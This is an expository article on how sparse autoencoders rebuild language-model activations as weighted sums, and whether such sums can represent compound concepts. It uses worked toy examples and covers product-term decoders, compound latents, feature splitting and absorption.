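# Additive Decoding in Sparse Autoencoders and the Representation of Compound Concepts

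## How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by addition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks each internal state into a short list of components, each with a strength, and then rebuilds the state by adding up the components, each scaled by its strength. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, treat the components as a vocabulary. One component might respond to legal language, another to the colour yellow.

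A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum, which raises the question of whether a sum can express concepts that mean more than their parts. "Starbucks" means something more specific than "star" and "coffee" together, and a text can discuss both gender and surgery without being about gender reassignment surgery. The question combines at least three others, which need separate answers: whether the model's internal states are sums, whether networks build compounds from parts that they reuse, and whether the parts' effects on the model's output add up.

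### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers often take activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model first assigns to it) and the outputs of all previous layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

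Most dimensions, or neurons, do not have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network itself represents. The network can fit the extra features by giving each one its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little.

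Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features were made rarer, it began to store the others too, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. An active feature then looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this interference is rare when the features are rarely active. The paper left open how far this carries over to full-sized networks.

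If superposition is right, reading an activation means working out which features were added together to produce it, and in what amounts. With more features than dimensions, many different combinations give the same vector, and only the assumption that few features are active at once can narrow them down. Finding the exact solution is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder as a low-compute approximation, partly because it scales to large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 components for a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million components on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4.

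### From activation to code and back

The components are called latents, to keep them apart from features: a latent is what the autoencoder learned, and it may or may not match anything the network represents. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, whose own proposal is a decoder that also multiplies latents together, write the standard autoencoder in a form equivalent to this:

$$z = S(\mathrm{ReLU}(E^\top x + b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

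The first equation is the encoder. It compares the activation $x$ with each latent's column of the matrix $E$, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU). $S$ is any further step that sets more of the values to zero, and some autoencoders have none. The result $z$ is the code, a list of latent strengths that are mostly zero. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's fixed vector $d_i$, called its decoder direction, by the latent's strength and adds up the results.

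A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be $x = (2, 1)$ and the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$. The columns of $E$ are the same three vectors, the encoder constant is $-0.2$ for every latent, and the decoder constant is $(0.1, 0.1)$. The example omits the extra step $S$.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
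|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the activation | 2 | 1 | −2.2 |
| After the encoder constant | 1.8 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Strength after ReLU | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contribution to the sum | (1.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) |

The contributions and the decoder constant add up to $\hat{x} = (1.9, 0.9)$. This reconstruction differs from the original activation by 0.1 in each dimension, so the squared error is 0.02.

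### Keeping the code short

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of latents with a strength above zero, known as L0. In the toy case it is 2. Training cannot easily minimise a count, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no slope to follow. The older remedy is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

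The penalty pushes weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the latents that should be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the result as a systematic underestimate of how strongly features are present. In the toy example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the code $(1.8, 0.8, 0)$ has a reconstruction error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.52, for a total loss of 0.54. The code $(1.9, 0.9, 0)$ would rebuild the activation perfectly, but its loss is 0.56, so training favours the worse reconstruction.

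Gao and colleagues avoid this by using TopK selection as the step $S$. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ fixes L0 directly and no penalty is needed. The decoder is unchanged. They found that TopK gave lower reconstruction error than the penalised version at the same sparsity, and that the advantage was greater in larger autoencoders. In the toy case with $k = 1$, only latent 1 stays active, the reconstruction becomes $(1.9, 0.1)$ and the squared error rises to 0.82.

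Neither low error nor high sparsity guarantees that the latents are the right pieces. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure.

### What additivity asserts

The assumption at issue is narrow. For a given strength $z_i$, latent $i$ contributes $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, whichever other latents are active. "Regardless of context" is how Koromilas and colleagues put it. An equivalent test is to switch two latents on and off while holding the others fixed:

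$$\hat{x}(\text{both}) - \hat{x}(\text{only } i) - \hat{x}(\text{only } j) + \hat{x}(\text{neither}) = 0$$

For latents 1 and 2 above, this gives $(1.9, 0.9) - (1.9, 0.1) - (0.1, 0.9) + (0.1, 0.1) = (0, 0)$. An interaction term is anything in a decoder that makes the result differ from zero for some pair of latents. An additive decoder has none by construction, however badly it fits the data. Whether the activations themselves have this form is an empirical question.

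The encoder is not linear, even though the decoder is additive. The toy encoder maps $(2, 0)$ to the code $(1.8, 0, 0)$ and $(-1.6, -1.2)$ to $(0, 0, 1.8)$. The two activations add up to $(0.4, -1.2)$, whose code is $(0.2, 0, 0.2)$, while the two codes add up to $(1.8, 0, 1.8)$. Adding the second activation reduced latent 1 from 1.8 to 0.2. So a latent's direction is fixed, but its strength can depend heavily on what else is in the activation. TopK adds another dependence, because a latent can join the $k$ that are kept only by displacing another, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. Koromilas and colleagues call their encoder linear, but this is true only of the matrix multiplication before ReLU and $S$.

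The network is also nonlinear. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but each layer computes its output as a nonlinear function of what came before. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines what happens when an experimenter adds a vector to the stream at one layer. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the changed input, so the stream further on does not simply shift by the same vector. The decoder's weighted sum therefore does not establish whether two latents have additive effects on behaviour, which is the question *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) starts from.

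People most often confuse additivity with the linear representation hypothesis, usually put as "features are directions". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the phrase in machine learning. That paper called a representation linear if each feature has a direction and several features together appear as the weighted sum of their directions. It added that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation is linear. Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second, which Olah thought much deeper, is that features behave linearly, meaning that combining them adds their vectors and that a more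 intense feature has a proportionally longer vector.

Representing each concept as a single direction and combining concepts by addition are separate properties, and a network can have either without the other. If a network places the months of the year around a circle, month has no single direction, but its vector can still add to the vectors of other features. Now suppose a network writes one vector for "cat", another for "happy", and a third, at right angles to both, only when the two occur together. A linear probe, which scores an activation by its match with one fixed vector, would detect each concept perfectly, but the activation for a happy cat would not be the sum of the "cat" and "happy" vectors.

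Good linear readout is therefore weak evidence for additivity, which is the property the additive decoder needs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats linear readout and additivity as separate formulations of the hypothesis, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates how a network writes a feature from how later layers can read it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on the correct wording of the hypothesis.

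### Four ways for concepts to go together

How much a sum can express depends on what kind of combination it has to express, and the word "composition" covers several.

Sometimes two concepts occur together without forming a compound. For example, when a sports report quotes a football manager, a latent for quoted speech and a latent for football can both be active at the same token. A list of the two concepts and their strengths is then a complete description, because the concepts share only a position in the text.

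A yellow shovel is different, because both properties belong to one object. Bolik and colleagues expect its code to contain the latents for "shovel" together with the latents for "yellow", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The active latents are therefore the union of the two sets of latents, even though yellow shovels are the intersection of yellow things and shovels. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) contrasts this arrangement with one that has a separate unit for every pair of colour and shape. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 units if each property has its own unit and 100 if each pair does. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart, because a linear probe for "red" would succeed even on the code with 100 units, none of which stands for red alone.

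Other compounds have a meaning that can't be worked out from their parts. For example, "kick the bucket" means "die", which can't be inferred from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Koromilas and colleagues put "Starbucks" in the same class and base their argument against additive decoders on it. A compound latent represents such a combination as a whole, rather than one of its parts.

Finally, binding concerns who does what to whom, or which property belongs to which object. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same for a capybara perched on a duck, so it represents both animals but not which one is on top.

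Researchers use "composition" in several senses, and a claim that autoencoders do or do not capture it can easily be true in one sense and false in another. Olah uses the word for independent features that jointly describe an object, such as a yellow shovel. Koromilas and colleagues use it for compounds with emergent meanings, and also for a stem with its suffixes, as in "administrators". Wattenberg and Viégas call binding "relational composition". *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* applies the term to effects on the model's output that sum, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) is about "compositional generalisation", which concerns new combinations of known parts.

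The sense of "composition" relevant to reusable parts is stricter than most. In this sense, a network composes a compound's representation by building it from the representations of its parts, using a rule that it reuses across compounds. The representation of "yellow shovel" is composed only if the rule that joins "yellow" to "shovel" also joins "yellow" to "car". Two latents do not meet this condition just by being active at the same token, however often that happens.

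## What a weighted sum can and cannot say about a compound concept

Koromilas and colleagues argue that an autoencoder with an additive decoder can represent the word "Starbucks" in two ways, both unsatisfactory. It can activate separate latents for "star" and "coffee", but then the code is the same as for any text that involves a star and coffee. Or it can give Starbucks its own latent, but then it no longer explains the word through simpler parts. With their multiplying decoder, "star" and "coffee" can jointly add something that neither adds alone. In their illustration, the two concepts lie along two axes, and their product points along a third, perpendicular axis called "Brand".

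Contrary to the argument's first claim, a sum can produce the compound's extra meaning if the dictionary has one more latent. The second claim is that a sum cannot separate the compound from a mere co-occurrence, but no decoder can do so when the encoder has given both cases the same code. A small example shows both points.

### Measuring what the parts leave out

Whether a compound contains more than its parts has a numerical answer if we can observe the activation $x$ in four conditions:

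$$\Delta = x(\text{both}) - x(\text{first only}) - x(\text{second only}) + x(\text{neither})$$

This is the second difference. It is always zero for latents in an additive decoder, but here $x$ is the network's own activation and we are switching concepts in the text, so it may or may not be zero.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses the same quantity to measure how pairs of inputs, such as "not" and "good", jointly influence a model's prediction. It is zero when the two inputs do not interact, because adding one has the same effect whether or not the other is present. For a single number such as a prediction score, it can also be positive or negative. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that a positive value means the pair is worth more together than separately, and a negative value means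 it is worth less. For an activation, the quantity is a vector, whose direction may also have a meaning.

The best-known example of a zero second difference is the equation King − Man + Woman = Queen, which Olah cites in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* as one of the intuitions behind linear representations. The two concepts here are "royal" and "female". "Man" is neither, "king" is only royal, "woman" is only female, and "queen" is both. Rearranging the equation gives Queen − King − Woman + Man = 0. To the extent that the equation holds, a sum completely describes the compound concept "queen".

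Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model can handle unseen combinations of familiar concepts only if its representations are sums of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only partially in the vision models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, but the models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues therefore see additivity as necessary for a compositional representation, while Koromilas and colleagues see it as the obstacle. The disagreement is partly about which compounds they have in mind, since colours and shapes combine freely and predictably but brand names do not.

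To see what happens with a brand name, suppose that activations have three dimensions and take these values:

| Text involves | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither concept | (0, 0, 0) |
| A star | (1, 0, 0) |
| Coffee | (0, 1, 0) |
| Starbucks | (1, 1, 1) |

The second difference is $(1,1,1) - (1,0,0) - (0,1,0) + (0,0,0) = (0,0,1)$. The third dimension holds whatever the brand adds to its parts. The closest that a decoder with one latent along "star" and one along "coffee" can get to Starbucks is $(1,1,0)$, a squared error of 1. Tilting the two directions would spread the error over the four cases but could not remove it, because two latents and a constant can only reach points in a single plane, and no plane contains all four points. Koromilas and colleagues are right that star and coffee latents alone are not enough.

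A non-zero second difference shows that two concepts interact, but the interaction need not be meaningful. The discussion thread *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments in which linear probes could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features (true when exactly one is present) from the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. If the second difference were zero, no linear probe could do this. Its scores for "both" and "neither" would add up to the same total as its scores for the two single cases, so no threshold could separate the two pairs. The probe would get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if the cases are equally common.

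One participant in the thread suspected that the network was computing the exclusive-or only as a side effect. If some attention heads or neurons help to compute both features, the two features compete for them, and the vector for each changes slightly when the other is present. Another participant, using a different model and different features, scored above 90% on the separate features but only up to 75% on their exclusive-or, so it is unclear how general the effect is. If the interference explanation is right, a systematic second difference can arise even between concepts that do not form a compound.

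### Three repairs

At least three methods can supply the missing $(0,0,1)$ while keeping the star and coffee latents. The first adds a brand latent with the direction $(0,0,1)$. The second adds a Starbucks latent with the direction $(1,1,1)$, which is a compound latent in the usual sense. The third adds no latent, and the decoder instead multiplies the strengths of "star" and "coffee" and adds $(0,0,1)$ times the product. All three can reconstruct the four activations exactly.

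| | Brand latent | Starbucks latent | Product term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Code for Starbucks | star 1, coffee 1, brand 1 | Starbucks 1 | star 1, coffee 1 |
| Active latents for Starbucks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| What a reader can recover from the code | The parts and the addition | The whole | The parts |

The dilemma that Koromilas and colleagues describe omits the brand latent. An autoencoder with this latent has a purely additive decoder, yet its code for the brand shows both parts and differs from the code for a text that only mentions a star and coffee. This is possible because additivity over latents does not imply additivity over concepts. When the two concepts form the compound, a third latent also activates. The network has already computed that the text is about a brand and represented this in the third dimension, so the encoder only has to read it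 out.

How much the brand latent explains depends on what else activates it. If it also responds to other companies, such as Apple and Google, then Starbucks is decomposed into a sum of three general concepts, though only loosely, since a celebrity's coffee company might produce the same three. If it responds only to Starbucks, it is as specific as the Starbucks latent, and the only gain is that the latents for the parts remain active alongside it.

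Koromilas and colleagues give examples that hint at the general version. In a sentence about espresso and beer, their autoencoder had latents for "star" and for "coffee, tea" active at the word "Starbucks". For the standard autoencoder, they list only one of the 64 latents it had available at each token. That latent's top tokens are "Apple" and "Google", and they count this as a failure to represent the composed meaning. But a sum would need a latent for company names as one of its pieces, and a coffee latent may well have been active too.

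The Starbucks latent gives the shortest code but hides the most about how the concept relates to "star" and "coffee". Its direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each of theirs, so someone could find the connection by comparing decoder directions, but not by reading the code for a given token. Someone who searched a corpus for text about coffee by looking for the coffee latent would miss every mention of Starbucks.

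With the product term, the decoder adds a brand component when "star" and "coffee" are both active, but the reader sees only those two latents and has to look up the pair in the decoder's weights to find that component. Koromilas and colleagues object to this same pair of latents in an additive autoencoder because, they argue, it cannot be distinguished from co-occurrence.

### Identical codes give identical reconstructions

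Now suppose a magazine describes a film star drinking coffee, and the activation is $(1,1,0)$. Both concepts are present, but the brand is not.

The autoencoder with the brand latent reconstructs this case exactly, with star and coffee active and brand inactive. The one with the Starbucks latent can too, if its encoder turns "star" and "coffee" off when the brand component is present. For example, it can use the match vectors $(1,0,-1)$ for star, $(0,1,-1)$ for coffee and $(0,0,1)$ for Starbucks, with ReLU and no constants. The activation $(1,1,1)$ then activates only the Starbucks latent, while $(1,1,0)$ activates star and coffee.

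The product decoder gets this case wrong. It receives 1 for star and 1 for coffee, multiplies them, and returns $(1,1,1)$, adding a brand that isn't in the text.

Gender reassignment surgery, another example from Koromilas and colleagues, is a more realistic version of the problem. Their autoencoder has one latent for surgery and repair and another for transgender topics, and they interpret the interaction as narrowing surgery to a particular kind. But a report on a transgender athlete's knee operation might activate the same two latents. If it did so at the same strengths, the decoder would add the same component, whatever the network's activation contained.

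The problem isn't specific to products. A decoder is a function of the code, so if an encoder $f$ gives two activations the same code, any decoder $g$ must give them the same reconstruction:

$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$$

If two activations $x$ and $x'$ have the same code, any decoder, whether a weighted sum or a deep neural network, must give them the same reconstruction. The combined squared error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|^2$, which is reached when the reconstruction is halfway between them. For $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, the best reconstruction is $(1,1,0.5)$, with a combined squared error of 0.5.

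The encoder therefore has to distinguish Starbucks from the coffee-drinking star. If it gives them different codes, by activating a brand latent for one of them, an additive decoder can reconstruct both. If it gives them the same code, neither an additive nor a polynomial decoder can. Koromilas and colleagues keep the standard form of encoder but train it together with the polynomial decoder. Its weights may end up different as a result, but the decoder can still separate the two concepts only if their codes differ.

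The difference could show up in the strengths of the latents rather than in which latents are active. The encoder might activate "star" and "coffee" more weakly for the film star, making their product smaller. In the toy case this helps only partly, because the same strengths also control the star and coffee components. The best compromise sets both strengths to about 0.68, which reduces the squared error for $(1,1,0)$ from 1 to 0.42 but understates both concepts by almost a third.

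The encoder also has to choose when several codes fit the same activation. Suppose a dictionary contains latents for star, coffee, brand and Starbucks. The activation $(1,1,1)$ can be reconstructed perfectly from star plus coffee plus brand, from Starbucks alone, or from half of each code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* makes the general point that an encoder is meaningful only insofar as it selects consistently among the many codes that fit. So whether the code for Starbucks contains "coffee" can depend on the encoder's selection, even when the activation and the reconstruction are fixed. Training for sparsity favours the single Starbucks latent here.

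In practice, encoders do not reliably keep the parts active, even when a compound seems to be nothing more than its parts. Bolik and colleagues first used synthetic activations built from 70 known features, and found that sufficiently wide autoencoders represented a combined input with roughly the union of the latents for its parts. For language models, they built 200 sequences that began with a bare noun and added as many as five compatible adjectives. They put each phrase in the same sentence frame and compared the latents active at the noun. The adjectives changed the active latents far more than people would judge the concept to have changed. They conclude that, outside idealised settings, codes do not combine like simple lists of features. This weakens the case that the brand latent describes what trained autoencoders do, although the example still answers the claim that a sum could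 not represent a compound.

### What a product term can save

When latents are simply on or off, the product of two strengths is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Dhamdhere and colleagues call a function that is non-zero only when every member of a set is present an interaction function. Their uniqueness proof uses the fact that any function of on/off features is a weighted sum of such functions. So for two latents, a constant, two fixed directions and one product can exactly fit any four activations, one for each on/off combination. An additive decoder can do the same with an extra latent that comes on only when both concepts are present. The product decoder computes the conjunction from the code, whereas in the additive autoencoder the encoder has to detect it and include it in the code.

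Computing a compound concept in the decoder saves a dictionary entry. This could matter a great deal, because the 16,384 latents that Koromilas and colleagues train form about 134 million pairs, too many for any practical dictionary to give each its own latent. Their decoder builds the vector it adds for each pair from a small shared set of directions instead of storing each vector separately, which increases the autoencoder's size by only about 3% for GPT-2 Small.

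Product terms also reduce the number of active latents needed. Suppose TopK selection allows only two. The star, coffee and brand latents can't all be active for Starbucks, so the best available code leaves a squared error of 1. The product decoder reaches zero error with just the star and coffee latents. The Starbucks latent also reaches zero error, but the code then no longer represents star and coffee separately.

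These savings depend on how reliably the extra component is present when both latents are active. Suppose "star" and "coffee" are both active with strength 1, and a fraction $p$ of those cases are mentions of Starbucks. The best fixed addition in the third dimension is $p$, the average of the values it has to fit. The mean squared error is $p(1-p)$, compared with $p$ for the same two latents without a product.

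| Share of joint activity that is Starbucks | Error without a product | Error with the best product | Error with a brand latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The product term removes nine tenths of the error at 90% but only a tenth at 10%, where the brand component it adds is so small that it misrepresents Starbucks almost as badly as having no product term. A product term therefore summarizes a dependable regularity well but is poor at distinguishing the regular case from its exceptions.

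Products also scale differently with concept strength. If the whole Starbucks activation doubled to $(2,2,2)$, an additive decoder could match it exactly by doubling the strengths of the brand latent and its parts. With star and coffee at 2, the product decoder gives $(2,2,4)$, because doubling both strengths quadruples their product. This helps only if the network's own interactions grow in the same way.

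### What a dictionary of compounds hides

Koromilas and colleagues accept that an additive autoencoder with enough capacity could learn morphemes, words and phrases side by side, reconstruct activations well and support interventions on the model. They argue that it would still be a poor explanation because it would not connect compounds to their constituents. "Star", "coffee" and "Starbucks" would be three independent dictionary entries, and "administrators" would have no visible relation to its stem or suffix.

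This is a fair criticism of how readable a dictionary with compound latents is. In the toy example, the code for Starbucks has nothing in common with the code for coffee, even though their activations overlap. But the criticism does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that additive reconstruction "cannot capture compositional structure", because the brand latent shows that a sum can represent the parts separately from what the compound adds to them.

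The connection between a compound latent and its parts may also survive in the decoder directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a way to look for it with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents for GPT-2, and the second was trained to reconstruct each latent's direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy and "German". The meta-SAE's decoder is also additive, so it recovered these plausible parts without multiplying any of them together.

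*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest ordinary autoencoders tested, which used TopK selection across a batch. For Matryoshka autoencoders, which aim to learn features at several levels of generality, the figure was 42%. The paper treats this percentage as a rough measure of how much information latents share. The unexplained variance could be what is unique to each concept, like the $(0,0,1)$ in Starbucks, or it could be structure that four pieces are too few to capture. Shared directions also don't prove that the network built its representation of Einstein from those pieces, since related concepts might end up with similar vectors for other reasons.

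Dedicated directions for compounds can also be useful to the network itself. Olah points out that with a separate unit for each pair of colour and shape, a later neuron can use a linear function to respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles. A linear function of separate colour and shape units can't do this, for the same reason that a probe can't read an exclusive-or from a sum. A language model could likewise use a dedicated direction for Starbucks if it has to treat Starbucks differently from other coffee and from other companies. A Starbucks latent would then accurately describe how the network represents Starbucks, even if it revealed little about stars or coffee.

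## Why sparse training gives compounds a latent of their own

A network may benefit from giving Starbucks its own direction, but an autoencoder can learn a latent for a compound even when the network has no separate direction for it and the compound is exactly the sum of its parts. This can happen because sparse training favors using one active latent instead of two.

### The price of two latents

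Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, $x = d_1 + d_2$, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder with one latent per feature activates both latents at strength 1. An autoencoder that also has a compound latent along the diagonal, $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, can rebuild $x$ by activating only that latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$.

| | Two latents for the parts | One compound latent |
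|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Representing two features with one compound latent lowers the L1 penalty, for the same reason that the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. The reduction grows with the number of parts. Four features at right angles, each with strength 1, have a total L1 of 4 as separate latents and 2 as a compound. The reduction shrinks as the directions align, because a compound of two such features with cosine similarity $c$ has an L1 of $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$, which reaches 2, the total for separate latents, when the directions coincide. This assumes that decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower L1 by lengthening its directions and shrinking its strengths. TopK selection has no L1 penalty, but it also favors compounds, since replacing two latents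 with one frees one of the $k$ places.

A compound latent reduces L1 only when both features are present. If they appear together in 4% of activations, the average reduction is $0.59 \times 0.04$, or about 0.02. Any reduction is worthwhile if the latent would otherwise be idle. In a full dictionary, the compound has to displace another latent, perhaps the only one that represents some other feature. We should therefore expect common combinations to get latents first, and larger dictionaries to include rarer ones.

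Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, considers where this incentive leads when the number of latents is unlimited. If two latents with different directions are active for the same activation, a single latent pointing straight at that activation would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for every direction in which activations lie, measured from the decoder constant, except for activations too close to the constant to be worth encoding. Nothing in the objective stops latents from becoming more specific than words, phrases or concepts, so only the limited size of the dictionary keeps latents for the parts in use.

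### Merged latents in toy models

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether training behaves this way, using data with known features. The data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input combined one feature from each set. They trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network placed each set along one axis, with its two features at opposite ends, so the four possible pairs lay on the diagonals. They then trained autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations.

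When both features in an input always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned latents for the pairs. Of the five autoencoders shown in detail, only one had a latent for any true feature. Anders and colleagues concede that the pairs are arguably the more natural description here, since only four kinds of activation occur.

The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently. A single diagonal latent no longer fits most of these activations, but two neighbouring diagonals together do. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, the diagonals rebuild the activation with a total strength of $\sqrt{2}\,a$, while the true features need $a + b$. These totals average 0.94 and 1.00 when the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty is therefore still slightly lower for the pairs, even though they no longer reduce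 the number of active latents.

In another variant, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, and more autoencoders found the true features, though not reliably. By the same arithmetic, the true features have the lower L1 penalty in this case, 0.63 against 0.77, so the L1 penalty does not explain why some autoencoders still learned pairs. Those autoencoders may have settled into a worse solution. Adding a penalty on decoder directions that are not at right angles did not help, because the four diagonals make the same angles with one another as the four features do.

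Two sets of two features are also a special case because they have as many pairs as features, while larger sets have more pairs than features. Anders and colleagues therefore expect autoencoders to learn the true features as the sets grow, but leave open what happens when two particular features are strongly correlated.

*Broken Latents* describes a test on data with four features at right angles, each present in 20% of inputs independently of the others. The autoencoder had eight latents, so the ideal solution would use four and leave four idle. Instead, the trained autoencoder left two idle, used one to duplicate another, and used one for the combination of two features. When both features were present, only the combination latent was active. Two such features occur together by chance in 4% of inputs, so a compound latent is not evidence that its features are related.

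The trick works only if the latents for the parts switch off when the compound latent switches on. For the first feature, the encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activations with $d_1 - d_2$, which is 1 when that feature is present alone and 0 when both are present. The decoder direction is still $d_1$. A tied autoencoder can't do this because it has to use the same vectors for encoding and decoding. In the same test, a tied autoencoder learned exactly the four features and left the other latents unused.

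### When a specific latent takes over part of a general one

*Broken Latents* reports that tied autoencoders for a real language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, still showed signs of merging. One difference is that real concepts often form hierarchies. For example, every Labrador is a dog, and every occurrence of the word "short" begins with an S.

Larger autoencoders often divide a general latent into narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and those starting with an upper-case "L". They do not regard this as a serious problem, because the split latents are easy to identify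 and together still cover the general concept.

Feature absorption is related to feature splitting but harder to notice. The general latent remains, but it fails to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. In one Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, a latent activated on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component in its direction as the general latent did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that component.

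Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and measured how strongly it preferred S to the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent affected this preference far more than switching off any other latent. Once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented and used the first letter as usual, and only the autoencoder's code failed to show it. By the same reasoning, an inactive coffee latent at the word "Starbucks" would be poor evidence that the network does not represent coffee there.

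The sparsity penalty is the same as for any other pair, 1.41 for one latent and 2 for two. But absorption is easier to reach because it needs no extra latent. Independent features need three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", while two are enough if the second feature never occurs without the first. In a toy model with one latent per feature, Chanin and colleagues found that the latents matched the features perfectly when the features were independent. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the general latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

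Dorrell derives the same behaviour from a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. With only two latents, of strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, and an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions, it says that

$$-\cos\theta \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2} \;\text{ over inputs where } z_1 = 0$$

where $\bar{z}_2$ is the average of $z_2$ and latent 2 is sometimes inactive. Let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "Labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, so is "Labrador", so $z_2 = 0$ and the fraction is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning that both latents point in the same direction. A general latent and a specific one with different directions therefore can't coexist in an optimal dictionary if the specific one is active only alongside the general one. Splitting and absorption both get around this by making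 the latents mutually exclusive, as with "Labrador" and "dog, but not a Labrador". The condition also predicts merging for two latents that are never inactive together and have closely aligned directions.

In an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the training dataset, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. These results agree with the theory. However, the theory describes an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty and no constraints from the encoder, and a dictionary can meet the condition without being optimal.

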